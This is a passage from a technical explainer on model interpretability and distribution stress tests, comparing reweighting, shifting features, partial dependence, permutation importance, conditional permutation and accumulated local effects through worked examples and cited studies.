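The peak is plausible, but the curve to the right of it is less reliable. At τ = 1, the shift adds about 24.5 years to everyone's age. Everyone aged 41 or over is then past 65, and the oldest people in the data go from 90 to 114. The fall after middle age may therefore partly reflect how the models treat ages that were rare or absent in training.

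The effects are larger under reweighting, probably because other features change along with the stressed one. Giving older people more weight also increases the share of people who are married and work full time, which can affect the models' predictions too. Adding 20 years to a 22-year-old student's age leaves the other features unchanged, so the student is still single and works a few hours a week.

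Monteiro and Loubes trained gradient boosting and a random forest on the Boston Housing data and shifted five features. The mean predicted price responded clearly to the number of rooms and the percentage of "lower status" residents, while the curves for crime, air pollution and distance to employment centres were almost flat. Under reweighting, the curve for air pollution would slope downward. The slope formula, applied to the actual prices, gives a drop of about $3,900 in the mean price when mean pollution rises by one standard deviation. Prices vary with pollution in these districts, but the two models seem to get most of that information from other features.

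They also found that the variance of the models' predicted prices was higher when they shifted all districts closer to the employment centres. They attribute this to house prices being more varied near the centres, but their calculation changes the distance for the same districts rather than comparing houses near the centres with houses further away.

### How realistic moved rows are

Bachoc and colleagues worry that artificial rows may be outliers. They also object that raising one variable step by step ignores its correlations with the others. Loubes is a co-author of both papers. In the later one, he and Monteiro accept that their method creates new individuals, but reply that the projection ensures the new distribution "is not an outlier". They also write that it preserves the relationships between features.

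They are right that adding a constant to a column leaves its correlation with every other column unchanged. In the table, the covariance of X1 and X2 is 0.2 before and after the shift. But the shift changes the mix of X2 at a given value of X1. If the analyst adds 1 to X1 in every row, the rows that now have X1 = 1 are those that had X1 = 0, and 25% of them have a large deposit. In the original data, 50% of the rows with X1 = 1 had one. Reweighting keeps the original share of large deposits at each value of X1 but changes the correlation.

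The reply also doesn't address individual rows. Wasserstein distance measures how far rows move, and a short move can still end at an impossible value. Several problems are common:

- **Contradictory entries.** Adult Income records education both as a number and as a named level. Raising only the number can give someone a master's-level number and a high-school diploma.
- **Fractions.** Adding 0.4 to the number of children in every household gives no household a whole number.
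- **Values outside the range.** Education-Num ends at 16, for a doctorate. At τ = 1 the shift is about 4, which gives people with doctorates a value of about 20.
- **Yes/no features.** Raising the mean of X2 by 0.1 gives the values 0.1 and 1.1. The table's model approves applicants only when X2 is exactly 1, so it would approve nobody. A program that tested for X2 above 0.5 would behave identically on real data, yet approve the same 50% as before.

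A simple solution to the last problem is to change some rows from 0 to 1 instead of shifting the column. The analyst still has to decide which rows to change, and choosing them at random weakens the feature's links with the other features.

For a feature with a known range, the analyst can restrict the minimisation to permitted values. Suppose X1 can't exceed 2. Adding 0.5 to every row and then capping the values at 2 gives a mean of only 1.3. To reach 1.5, the 40 rows at X1 = 0 and the 20 rows at X1 = 1 must each rise by 0.83, while the rows at 2 stay where they are. The constant-shift formula ignores these limits, although Monteiro and Loubes state their general problem for a bounded region.

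The effect of unrealistic rows also depends on the model. A decision tree treats an Education-Num of 20 the same as 16, because it has no branches beyond the values in its training data. A linear model continues its slope and may give an extreme prediction. Before trusting a curve, the analyst should count the moved rows that fall outside the training range and measure how far each one is from the nearest real row.

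Moving the rows also works for neural networks and other models that need standardised inputs (each feature's mean is subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation), as long as the analyst keeps the mean and standard deviation from the training data and treats that step as part of the model f. If the analyst standardises the moved rows with their own mean instead, this subtracts the shift again and every curve comes out flat. Monteiro and Loubes write that their analysis would be compromised for models that need standardised inputs, so they used tree-based and generative models, which don't depend on the scale of a feature. Generative models, such as naive Bayes, describe how the features are distributed within each class.

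Units also cause a problem when a target involves several features. Suppose the lender wants to raise average total debt, and its data list mortgage debt in thousands of dollars and card debt in dollars. Raising mortgage debt by $1,000 then counts as a move of 1, while raising card debt by the same amount counts as a move of 1,000. The smallest total move therefore puts almost the entire increase on mortgages. Converting both columns to the same unit prevents this. The problem doesn't arise when the target is a single feature's mean.

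### Moving a quantile instead of the mean

A constant shift moves the whole column, but many questions concern only part of a distribution. *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets targets for quantiles. In one of its examples, economists expect a country's median wage to fall from $2,000 to $1,800 and want to know whether they can still rely on their forecasting model. The analyst can also hold the lower part of a distribution in place and raise only its upper tail, or widen a feature's range by moving its minimum and maximum.

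Reweighting can meet some of these targets. For example, to make the median wage $1,800, we give people who earn that much or less half of the total weight. If they are 40% of the data, each of them gets a weight of 1.25 and everyone else gets 0.83. But Il Idrissi and colleagues want to test models on values that are rare or absent in the data. They also point out that every distribution has quantiles, while some have no finite mean.

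For a single feature, the squared Wasserstein distance is the average squared gap between the old and new quantile functions, which give the feature's value at each rank from lowest to highest. The problem is therefore to find the non-decreasing curve that passes through the chosen points and is closest to the old quantile function.

The exact solution changes only the values that violate a target and moves them just far enough to meet it. In the wage example, the 10% of people who earned between $1,800 and the old median all get exactly $1,800. This leaves nobody with a wage between $1,800 and $2,000, so the model is never tested in that range. It also ties people who earned different wages, which disturbs the rank correlations with other features.

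To avoid the gap, Il Idrissi and colleagues use a smooth curve:

1. Choose the quantiles to fix and their new values, including the new minimum and maximum.
2. Between each pair of neighbouring targets, fit a polynomial to the old quantile function by least squares. It must meet both targets and never decrease.
3. Find each row's rank on the feature, and replace its value with the new quantile at that rank.
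4. Run the model on the new rows.

The method expresses the condition that the polynomial never decreases in terms of sums of squares, which makes each fit a convex problem with one solution. In the paper's tests, polynomials of degree 7 or less were often accurate enough. If the new curve rises strictly, all rows keep their ranks, so the rank correlations stay the same. The method guarantees only that the curve doesn't fall, because a best strictly rising curve may not exist. The curves in both case studies did rise strictly.

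The first case study used 15,390 attempts to put out small fires with sound waves. A neural network with one layer of 100 neurons predicted whether the flame went out, and it was right for 94% of the validation data. It predicted that the flame would go out in every attempt with an airflow above 12.3 metres per second. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore moved the 80% quantile of airflow, originally 12, to values between 9.5 and 14.5. They kept the minimum, the maximum and the quantiles from 10% to 60% fixed.

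Raising the quantile increased the share of fires that the network predicted would go out, and larger moves changed more predictions. Small moves changed some predictions around 12 metres per second, but none between 7 and 10 or between 13 and 17. The network's predictions are therefore stable in those two ranges. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the network is also reliable there, but they had no outcomes for the moved rows to test this. Some of those rows may also be physically impossible. The experimenters set the sound frequency and the distance to the flame and measured the resulting airflow, so it may not be possible to change airflow alone.

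The second case study doesn't have this problem, because it used a formula for a river's highest annual water level, which gives the correct answer for any input. The main input of interest was the Strickler coefficient, which is lower for rougher riverbeds. Il Idrissi and colleagues widened its range from 20–50 to 5–65, to cover riverbeds from thick algae to smooth concrete. They also changed the distributions of three other inputs. The mean water level and its usual range hardly moved, but the maximum rose steeply. In the formula, lowering the coefficient from 20 to 5 multiplies the river's depth by 4^0.6, about 2.3.

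They then trained a neural network on 500,000 results from the formula, as a faster replacement. The network explained 99.5% of the variance in water levels in both the training and validation data. But when they widened the coefficient's range in the same way, the network's highest predicted level didn't rise. A safety engineer who relied on the validation score would have missed the worst floods. This is the strongest evidence here for moving rows, because the failure lies outside the original data, where reweighting can't reach, and comparing the network with the formula shows that the network is wrong.

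### Choosing between the two

The lender should reweight when different people will apply, and move rows when the same people will apply with different values. It also has to consider whether it needs an error rate and whether the test set covers the values of interest.

| Situation | Method | Reason or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| More applicants like today's older ones | Reweight | Keeps the deposits and outcomes that go with each age |
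| The same applicants apply later, with unchanged deposits | Move | Changes age and leaves the other columns alone |
| Inflation raises every income | Move | Multiply incomes by the expected factor; adding a constant would be wrong |
| The error rate matters and the feature may affect outcomes | Reweight | Moved rows have no valid labels |
| A sensor or data pipeline records values differently | Move | Keep the original labels, because the cases themselves haven't changed |
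| The target lies outside the data, or few effective rows remain | Move | Check how the model treats unfamiliar values |
| Only a tail or the range of a feature changes | Move, with quantile targets | Reweighting also works if the data already cover the new values |
| A yes/no feature or category becomes more common | Reweight | To move rows instead, switch whole values and avoid fractions |
| Does the model respond to this feature at all? | Move | Try several shifts, since small ones may not cross a threshold |
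| Running the model is slow or expensive | Reweight | Uses the stored predictions |

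## How stress curves differ from partial dependence and permutation importance

Analysts usually study a feature's effect on a model with partial dependence or permutation importance, which are better known than stress tests. All three methods change one column of the test set and then average a result, so they are easy to confuse. But they measure different things, and on the 100-row table they rank the two features in opposite orders.

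### Partial dependence and permutation importance

The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Leo Breiman introduced the two methods separately in 2001. *Partial dependence* is the model's average prediction when the feature has the same value in every row. If z_i stands for the other features of row i, the partial dependence at a value v is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, z_i).

To find the partial dependence at an age of 30, the lender enters 30 in the age column of every row, runs the model on all the rows and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve. The calculation doesn't use the labels. Before averaging, each row's predictions form a separate curve, f(v, z_i), called an *individual conditional expectation* curve.

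*Permutation importance* is the rise in the model's error when the analyst shuffles the feature's values among the rows. Breiman designed it for random forests and measured each tree's error on the rows that the tree hadn't learned from. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe a version for any model:

1. Compute the model's error.
2. Shuffle the feature's column, leaving the other columns and the labels in place.
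3. Run the model on the shuffled rows and compute the error again.
4. Subtract the old error from the new one, or divide the new one by the old one.
5. Do the same for every other feature.

In one example, a random forest predicts heart disease from 13 features of 270 patients. The most important feature is the number of major blood vessels visible in a scan, and shuffling its values raises the classification error by about 87%.

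With a loss L, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, the importance from a single shuffle is

(1/n) Σ L(f(x_π(i), z_i), y_i) − (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i, z_i), y_i),

where π(i) is the row whose value row i receives. The result depends on the shuffle. In the 100-row table, the error rate after shuffling X2 is 50% on average, but it has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points from one shuffle to the next. Averaging 25 shuffles reduces that to 1 point. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, also recommends repeating the shuffle.

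### What each method changes

Stress curves, partial dependence and permutation importance differ in whether they change a feature's own distribution, its relationship to the other features and its relationship to the labels. They also differ in whether they report predictions or errors.

| Method | The feature's own distribution | Links to other features | Link to labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
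| Reweighting | Changes | Keeps the mix of other features at each value | Keeps the mix of labels at each value | Predictions or errors |
| Moving rows by a constant | Shifts | Keeps each row's other features, so the mix at each value changes | Old labels may no longer apply | Predictions |
| Partial dependence | Becomes a single value | Breaks | Doesn't use labels | Predictions |
| Permutation importance | Stays the same | Breaks | Breaks | Rise in error |

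Permutation importance can use the original labels, which often no longer apply to rows moved for a stress curve. Shuffling age gives the model someone else's age, but the borrower and the outcome are still the real ones. Permutation importance then measures how often the model errs with that wrong information.

### What each method averages

**Reweighting averages the conditional mean curve.** The earlier formula for forecasting an error rate works for any quantity g_i that an aggregate averages, including predictions. If p(v) is the share of rows in which the feature equals v, w(v) is their weight and m(v) is the average of g among them, then

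(1/n) Σ w_i g_i = Σ over v of p(v) w(v) m(v).

The product p(v)w(v) is the new share of rows at v, so the stressed aggregate is an average of m(v), the *conditional mean curve*, weighted by these shares. When g is the prediction, a plot of m(v) is called an *M-plot*, short for marginal plot.

Reweighting X1 alone therefore cannot move the class-1 share outside the range from 25% to 75%, or the error rate outside 10% to 30%. For the same reason, a response curve smooths out the conditional mean curve. If a model fails only for applicants aged 40 to 42, raising the average age spreads that failure over the whole response curve, while a plot of the error rate by age shows it at those ages. The M-plot is harder to estimate for continuous features, because few rows share an exact value and the analyst has to choose how wide a neighbourhood to average over.

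**Moving rows averages the model's response with the other features fixed.** Adding d to the column gives the mean prediction

(1/n) Σ f(x_i + d, z_i).

Both partial dependence and the shift keep each row's z_i, but partial dependence evaluates every row's individual curve at the same value v, while the shift evaluates each curve at that row's own new value. If the feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features, or if the feature is independent of them, the change in the mean prediction equals the average of PD(x_i + d) − PD(x_i), so the lender can calculate it from the partial dependence curve alone.

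A stress curve and a partial dependence curve can differ. Suppose a model on the 100-row table predicts X1² × X2. Adding 0.5 to X1 raises its mean prediction by 0.825, but the partial dependence curve implies a rise of 0.625. The shift has more effect because rows with a high X1 usually have X2 = 1, and raising X1 increases the prediction most in those rows.

**Shuffling averages over all pairings of rows.** In a random shuffle, row i is equally likely to receive the value of any row k, so the expected loss is

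(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_k L(f(x_k, z_i), y_i).

A shuffled feature keeps its distribution but becomes independent of the other features and the labels. Replacing L with f gives the expected mean prediction after a shuffle, which is the average of PD(x_k) over the feature's observed values. For X2 in the table, this is (0 + 1) / 2, or 50%, the same class-1 share as before the shuffle. We can therefore detect that the predictions got worse only by comparing them with the labels.

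### Reliance and errors in the 100-row table

The model in the table predicts class 1 exactly when X2 is 1. Setting X1 to 0, 1 or 2 in every row changes no predictions, so the partial dependence of X1 is flat at 50% and its permutation importance is zero. The partial dependence of X2 rises from 0% to 100%. Shuffling X2 makes each prediction equally likely to be right or wrong, so the expected error rate rises 32 points, from 18% to 50%.

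The error rates under stress lead to the opposite conclusion. The table below compares the earlier stress on X1, which raises its mean to 1.5, with a stress on X2 that raises its share of ones to 60%.

| Measure | X1 (not used) | X2 (used) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 50% at every value | 0% at X2 = 0, 100% at X2 = 1 |
| Permutation importance | 0 points | 32 points |
| Class-1 share under reweighting | 50% to 62.5% | 50% to 60% |
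| Error rate under reweighting | 18% to 23.3% | 18% to 18% |

An error curve shows where a model makes mistakes but doesn't measure how much the model relies on a feature. The curve for X1 shows that the model makes more mistakes among applicants with X1 = 2, so a lender might review those cases by hand. The permutation importance of X2 shows how much the model depends on correct deposit data. If a software fault matched deposits to the wrong applicants, the model would be no better than a coin toss.

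Neither partial dependence nor permutation importance always shows whether a model uses a feature. In the earlier example of two coins, where the model predicts class 1 when exactly one shows heads, the partial dependence of each coin is flat at 50%. Permutation importance detects that the model uses both coins if the labels match the predictions, because shuffling either one raises the error rate from 0% to 50%. But it misses the coin in a model that approves applicants by a coin toss unrelated to repayment, because shuffling the tosses doesn't change the expected error rate. Counting the predictions that change, as with moved rows, detects the feature's use in both examples.

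### A linear model in which the effects cancel

A linear model shows how far the methods can disagree about a feature the model does use. Let f = b₁X1 + b₂X2, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is r.

Raising the mean of X1 by d through reweighting changes the mean prediction by (b₁ + r b₂)d. The b₁d term is the model's direct response to X1. The r b₂d term arises because rows with a high X1 also tend to have a high X2 if r is positive, so the mean of X2 rises by rd. The formula is exact for jointly normal features. For other distributions, b₁ + r b₂ is still the slope at zero stress, because it equals the covariance of X1 and f divided by the variance of X1. Adding d to X1 in every row instead leaves X2 unchanged and changes the mean prediction by b₁d. The partial dependence curve is a straight line with the same slope, b₁.

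Permutation importance is measured here with squared error, assuming that f is the true regression, so the labels equal f plus noise that averages zero whatever the features are. The noise adds the same amount to the error before and after the shuffle, so it cancels in the difference. The importance is therefore the average squared change in the prediction, which is the average of b₁²(X1′ − X1)², where X1′ is the shuffled value. X1 and X1′ are independent with variance 1, so their average squared difference is 2 and the importance is 2b₁².

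Suppose b₁ = 1, b₂ = −2 and r = 0.5. Raising the mean of X1 by 1 through reweighting directly adds 1 to the mean prediction. It also raises the mean of X2 by 0.5, which subtracts 1 from the mean prediction, so the response curve is flat even though the model uses X1.

| Measure | Formula for X1 | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope under reweighting | b₁ + r b₂ | 0 | −1.5 |
| Slope under moving, and of partial dependence | b₁ | 1 | −2 |
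| Permutation importance (squared error) | 2b₁² | 2 | 8 |

The flat curve is still a correct forecast under the usual conditions for reweighting. The analyst's only mistake would be to conclude that the model ignores X1. Here, holding the mean of X2 fixed during the stress would restore the slope of 1.

### What happens when shuffled rows leave the data

Permutation importance shuffles one column, which can create combinations of values that no real person has. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. After a shuffle, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Those predictions count toward the importance score, but they may be arbitrary because the model never learned from such cases. Partial dependence has the same problem. Wright and colleagues point out that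 the curve for age averages, at age 70, over heart rates that only much younger patients reach in a stress test.

Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true effect. They generated 2,000 rows with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, and features 6 to 10 had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were independent except for the first two, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models, and averaged each feature's importance rank over 50 simulations. They later published a revised version of the paper with Zhou under a different title.

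Without correlation, all the models ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, even though all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked features 1 and 2 above feature 9 as well, whose coefficient is 20% larger. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. This fits a theorem in the paper that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's average importance on the training data depends only on its coefficient and variance, not on its correlations.

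More data reduced the error but didn't remove it. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of features 1 and 2 to 0.8, which made their correct average rank 4, counting from the least important. At high correlations, their average rank in the models fell as the sample grew, but it was still 5 or above with 5,000 rows.

To find the cause, they trained forests on 200 points with two strongly correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome. Where there was data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on the first feature. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from whichever training points fell in the same leaf, and in some trees those points matched the corner on the irrelevant feature instead of the first. Shuffling moves many rows into those corners, so the irrelevant feature appears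 to matter. Neural networks failed differently, with predictions in the corners that varied widely from one training run to the next.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation and found a smaller problem. At a correlation of 0.9, plain shuffling inflated the importance of features 1 and 2 in the random forest, but in the neural network their importance stayed close to 0.167. By the paper's own theorem, plain shuffling gives 2 × 1² × 1/12 = 0.167 for the true function whatever the correlation, so only the forest's increase is an extrapolation error. The paper treats 0.167 as wrong too, because its target is 0.033, the importance of what each feature adds to the other, which plain shuffling doesn't measure.

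Their results for Boston Housing are more alarming. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, and it explained about 92% of the variance in the test prices. When they shuffled the share of land zoned for large plots (zn), the mean squared error rose by about 220. The variance of the prices is only about 84, so the model did far worse than predicting the average price for every district. When they restricted the shuffle to realistic combinations, the importance of zn fell to 0.72, and highway access and the tax rate became the most important features. Shuffling is safe for a linear model only if the model has no products of features, because these can become enormous for combinations that never occur.

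Borgonovo and colleagues found little inflation in a random forest trained on the same data, probably because a tree can't predict a price outside the range in its training data.

### Shuffling among similar rows, or refitting

*Conditional permutation* shuffles a feature only among rows with similar values of the other features, so the shuffled rows resemble real ones. As Molnar and colleagues note, this also changes what the measure means. It now shows how much accuracy the model gets from information that the other features don't contain.

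In the 100-row table, the analyst can shuffle X2 separately within each value of X1. The error rate becomes 40% at X1 = 0, 50% at X1 = 1 and 40% at X1 = 2, or 42% overall. This gives X2 a conditional importance of 24 points, compared with 32 for the plain shuffle. It is lower because an applicant with X1 = 2 receives the deposit of another applicant with X1 = 2, which is often the same as their own.

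With continuous features, few rows match closely enough, so the analyst has to model how the feature depends on the others. Borgonovo and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Convert each feature to a normal scale by its ranks.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the result to the original scale.

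Because the last step uses ranks, no value can fall outside the observed range. The new rows have exactly the right distribution if the converted features are jointly normal, but real data may not meet this condition. The result also depends heavily on which restricted shuffle is used. Another one, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, left the importance of zn at 54 instead of 0.72.

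*Refitting* removes the feature, trains a new model and compares the two models' errors. It requires no unrealistic rows, but the result depends on the new model as well as the original. In the table, the best rule without X2 makes 34 errors instead of 18, so X2 is worth 16 points by this measure. Unlike the original model, the new rule can use X1 to make up for part of the loss. Another version shuffles the feature before training the new model, which keeps the number of columns the same.

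For the linear model above, conditional permutation gives 2b₁²(1 − r²) and refitting gives b₁²(1 − r²), where 1 − r² is the variance of X1 that X2 doesn't explain. With b₁ = 1 and r = 0.5, these are 1.5 and 0.75. The factor of 2 arises because a shuffled value adds its own random variation, while a refitted model replaces the missing feature with its best estimate from X2. Hooker and Mentch also give the factor of 2 for models retrained on a shuffled column. This looks like a mistake, because such a model learns to give the useless column almost no weight, so its error should match that of a model trained without the column.

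They also compared the two approaches on hourly bicycle rentals, which a random forest predicted from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values in the finished model, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The dataset also records how warm the air feels, so a new forest could probably use that instead. The second ranking is therefore the better guide for an analyst choosing which sensors to keep. The first is better for predicting what happens if the thermometer fails tomorrow, though it may include extrapolation errors.

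### Accumulated local effects

For curves of predictions, there is a way to avoid most of the unrealistic rows without mixing in the effects of other features. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposes *accumulated local effects* (ALE):

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of rows.
2. For each row, run the model with the feature at the lower edge of the row's interval and again at the upper edge, keeping the row's other features.
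3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval upwards, and shift the whole curve so that its average is zero.

In ALE, every altered row stays close to a real one. ALE takes the difference between two predictions made from the same row, so the other features cancel. If f = X1 + X2², for example, the term X2² is the same in both predictions and drops out when one is subtracted from the other. ALE also takes less computing, because it needs only two predictions per row. Partial dependence needs one per row for each point on the curve, so a 50-point curve takes 25 times as many.

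Apley tested the method on this function by fitting a decision tree with 100 leaves to 200 points scattered closely around the line where X1 equals X2. The ALE curves were close to the true straight line for X1 and the true parabola for X2. Partial dependence was much too high at low values of X1, because it averaged over a corner without data where the tree's predictions were too high. The two M-plots were nearly identical, since each showed the combined effect of both features. When Apley added noise and trained a neural network on each of 50 new datasets, the ALE curves were accurate every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

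The M-plots fail here only because Apley wants the separate effect of each feature. A lender forecasting approvals wants the combined effect.

ALE is also closely related to moving rows. For a smooth model, the slope of the ALE curve at a value v is the average rate at which predictions change with the feature among rows near v. The average of these slopes over all rows is the initial slope of the response curve when the analyst shifts the column. So moving rows and ALE agree for small shifts, and any disagreement with partial dependence comes from unrealistic combinations of feature values or from interactions between features.

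Interactions make all of these curves harder to read. If f = X1 × X2, with both features standard normal and correlation r between them, the partial dependence of X1 is flat at zero, while its ALE curve is the parabola r(v² − 1)/2. (Apley prints the formula without dividing by 2.) When r is positive, the parabola arises because X2 tends to be positive when X1 is high and negative when X1 is low. Neither curve describes the model well by itself, so the analyst should plot the prediction against both features together.

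Stress curves and partial dependence curves don't always differ on real data. Wright and colleagues drew both for their heart-disease model and found similar shapes for age, although age is strongly correlated with other features. Drawing both is an easy check, because if they agree, extrapolation probably isn't distorting the partial dependence curve much.

ALE doesn't yet provide a good importance score. Borgonovo and colleagues built a score from ALE by averaging the squared differences within the intervals, but it ranked the ten simulated features in the wrong order.

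### Which cases an importance score comes from

Permutation importance is a single number, but the analyst can break it down into a curve. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, define the *partial importance* at a value v as the average change in loss when the feature equals v in every row:

PI(v) = (1/n) Σ [L(f(v, z_i), y_i) − L(f(x_i, z_i), y_i)].

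PI(v) is partial dependence with a loss in place of the prediction. Averaging PI(v) over the feature's observed values gives the permutation importance, by the formula for all pairings.

In the 100-row table, setting X2 to 0 in every row makes the model always predict class 0. It is then wrong about the 50 rows with label 1, so the error rate is 50% and the partial importance is 32 points. Setting X2 to 1 gives the same error rate and partial importance.

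A partial importance curve and the error curve from a stress test both plot errors against one feature, but they can differ greatly. Partial importance at a value v is calculated with the feature set to v in every row, whereas the stress test's error rate at v uses only the rows that actually have that value. For X1, partial importance is zero at every value, while the actual error rates are 10%, 10% and 30%.

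Averaging over the shuffled values one row at a time gives each row's contribution to the permutation importance. In the table, each row the model gets right contributes 0.5 and each row it gets wrong contributes −0.5. Averaging these contributions at each value of X1 gives X2 an importance of 40 points at X1 = 0 and X1 = 1, and 20 points at X1 = 2. Knowing X2 therefore helps the model half as much at X1 = 2, where the error curve for X1 is highest, as at the other two values.

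Casalicchio and colleagues show in a simulation that an overall importance score can hide large differences between groups of rows. A third feature determined whether the outcome depended mainly on X1 or X2, and across all rows X1 and X2 were about equally important. When the third feature was 0, the importance of X1 was about 152 and that of X2 about 1.4, and these figures were reversed when it was 1.

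Importance scores also depend on the population. In a random forest for Boston Housing, the percentage of "lower status" residents had an importance of 32.0 and the average number of rooms 15.6. Among districts where that percentage was below 10, its importance was 10.4 and that of the number of rooms was 29.6. A lender's ranking of features may therefore change as its applicants change, even if the model stays the same.

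Adding up permutation importances can count an interaction twice. When two features interact, shuffling either one destroys the interaction, so both scores include all of it. Casalicchio and colleagues simulated three equally strong features, with an equally strong interaction between the first two. The first two had about twice the permutation importance of the third. Shapley values, which split the interaction between the two features, gave a ratio of about 1.5.

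### Recent guidance

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, advise analysts to decide which quantity they want before choosing how to estimate it. They show that several methods that textbooks put in separate families estimate the same quantity. Under squared error and with an ideal model, half of the conditional permutation importance equals the increase in loss from dropping the feature and refitting. Both equal the unscaled total Sobol' index, which is the average variance in the outcome that remains when all the other features are known. The equality doesn't hold for error rates. In the 100-row table, half of the conditional permutation importance is 12 points, while dropping the feature and refitting raises the error rate by 16 points.

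They also prove that, for an ideal model, permutation importance is zero exactly when the feature adds no information beyond the other features. They therefore dispute a common view that it detects only whether a feature is associated with the outcome on its own. The table supports part of their case. X1 is clearly associated with the label, since the share of rows with label 1 rises from 30% to 50% to 70% as X1 goes from 0 to 2, but its permutation importance is zero.

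Their proof wouldn't justify concluding that X1 is uninformative, though, because the table's model isn't ideal in their sense. Among rows with X2 = 0, label 1 occurs in 10% of those with X1 = 0 and 50% of those with X1 = 2, so a model that estimated probabilities would benefit from knowing X1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues want to use the model to learn about the world. For someone auditing a fixed model, a score of zero describes only that model.

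Other recent papers address the role of extrapolation more explicitly. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that estimates of permutation importance require the shuffled rows to fall where real data can occur, a condition that estimates of conditional importance don't need. *TRIP* (2025) provides a statistical test that warns when shuffled rows probably fall outside that region, and the analyst doesn't have to compute conditional scores to use it. In one of its simulations, the two dependent features scored much higher under plain shuffling than under conditional shuffling. The two independent features scored about the same under both, and the test correctly gave no warning for them.

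*xplainfi* lets the analyst choose which other features to condition on when shuffling a feature. Conditioning on none of them gives plain permutation, conditioning on all of them gives conditional permutation, and any selection in between is possible. A lender could, for example, shuffle income among people of similar age, regardless of occupation. Having to choose makes the analyst state the question precisely.

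| Question | Method | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How will approvals change if more applicants resemble today's older ones? | Reweighting, or an M-plot combined with a forecast of ages | Includes the effects of correlated features |
| At which values of a feature do errors cluster? | Error rate by value, or an error curve under reweighting | Doesn't show whether the model uses the feature |
| How do predictions change if everyone's value rises by a fixed amount? | Moving rows | Large shifts may create unrealistic rows |
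| How does the model's average prediction respond to this feature alone? | Partial dependence if features are nearly independent, ALE otherwise | Interactions can flatten or bend the curve |
| How much worse is this model if the column becomes scrambled? | Permutation importance | Repeat the shuffle and check for extrapolation |
| How much accuracy does this model get from information found only in this feature? | Conditional permutation | Depends on a good model of how the features are related |
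| How much accuracy would a new model lose without the feature? | Refitting | Describes the training method as well as the model |
| For which cases does the feature help most? | Partial importance, or importance averaged by group | Small groups give noisy results |
| Does the model use the feature at all? | Count the predictions that change when the feature changes | Try many values, including rare ones |

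## Separating a feature's own effect from that of correlated features

When the lender reweights its test set towards older applicants and the approval share rises, the cause could be age itself or something that tends to go with it, such as larger deposits. The lender can forecast the approval share without separating the two, but to know whether its model favours older people, it has to find out which feature is responsible.

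After shifting the mean of one feature, an analyst can first check how much the weighted mean of every other feature changes. In the 100-row table, raising the mean of X1 from 1 to 1.5 also raises the mean of X2 from 0.5 to 0.625. The features whose means change most are the main candidates for explaining part of the measured effect.

### Holding a second feature in place

Bachoc and colleagues propose stressing one feature's mean while keeping a second feature's mean where it was and forcing the covariance of the two to zero. Let t be the target mean for X1 and m₂ the current mean of X2. The weights must meet three conditions:

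- The mean of X1 is t.
- The mean of X2 is m₂.
- The mean of the product X1 × X2 is t × m₂.

The third condition makes the covariance zero, because covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages. If x_i and u_i are the values of X1 and X2 in row i, the KL-closest weights are

w_i = exp(ξ₁x_i + ξ₂u_i + ξ₃x_iu_i) / Z.

The test used 2,000 simulated rows with three normal features, X1, X2 and X3, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.5, and X3 was independent of both. Their coefficients were 1, 0 and −1, so X2 had no influence on the label. The noise was small, so the label was almost always 1 when X1 exceeded X3 and 0 otherwise.

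Under a plain stress, the curve for X2 still rises. In theory, moving the mean of X2 to its 95% quantile raises the share of ones from 50% to about 72%, because the mean of X1 rises half as much. With the three conditions imposed, the curve for X2 was flat, while X1 and X3 kept their influence.

For comparison, they computed Shapley values of 0.45, 0.06 and 0.49 for X1, X2 and X3. They object that one can't tell from a single small number whether X2 matters directly or only through X1. The objection holds for the kind of Shapley value they used, which keeps the correlations between features. X2 alone explains a quarter of the variance of X1, but it explains nothing more once X1 is known. The Shapley value averages these two cases. For X1 − X3, the score behind the labels, the average gives X2 exactly 0.0625.

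### What each condition does

The covariance condition wasn't necessary in this simulation. If the features are jointly normal, tilting their means doesn't change their variances or correlations. Stressing X2 with the mean of X1 fixed therefore doesn't change the distribution of X1, and the share of ones stays at 50%.

The slope of a plain response curve at zero stress is the slope of a one-feature regression. If the analyst holds the mean of X2 fixed, the slope for X1 at zero stress becomes X1's coefficient in a linear regression on both features. One multiple regression therefore gives the adjusted slopes for every feature without reweighting.

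In the 100-row table, the conditions have these effects when the mean of X1 rises to 1.5:

| Conditions on X2 | Class-1 share | Error rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 23.3% | 76 |
| Mean stays at 0.5 | 50% | 25.6% | 70 |
| Mean stays at 0.5, zero covariance with X1 | 50% | 27.5% | 59 |

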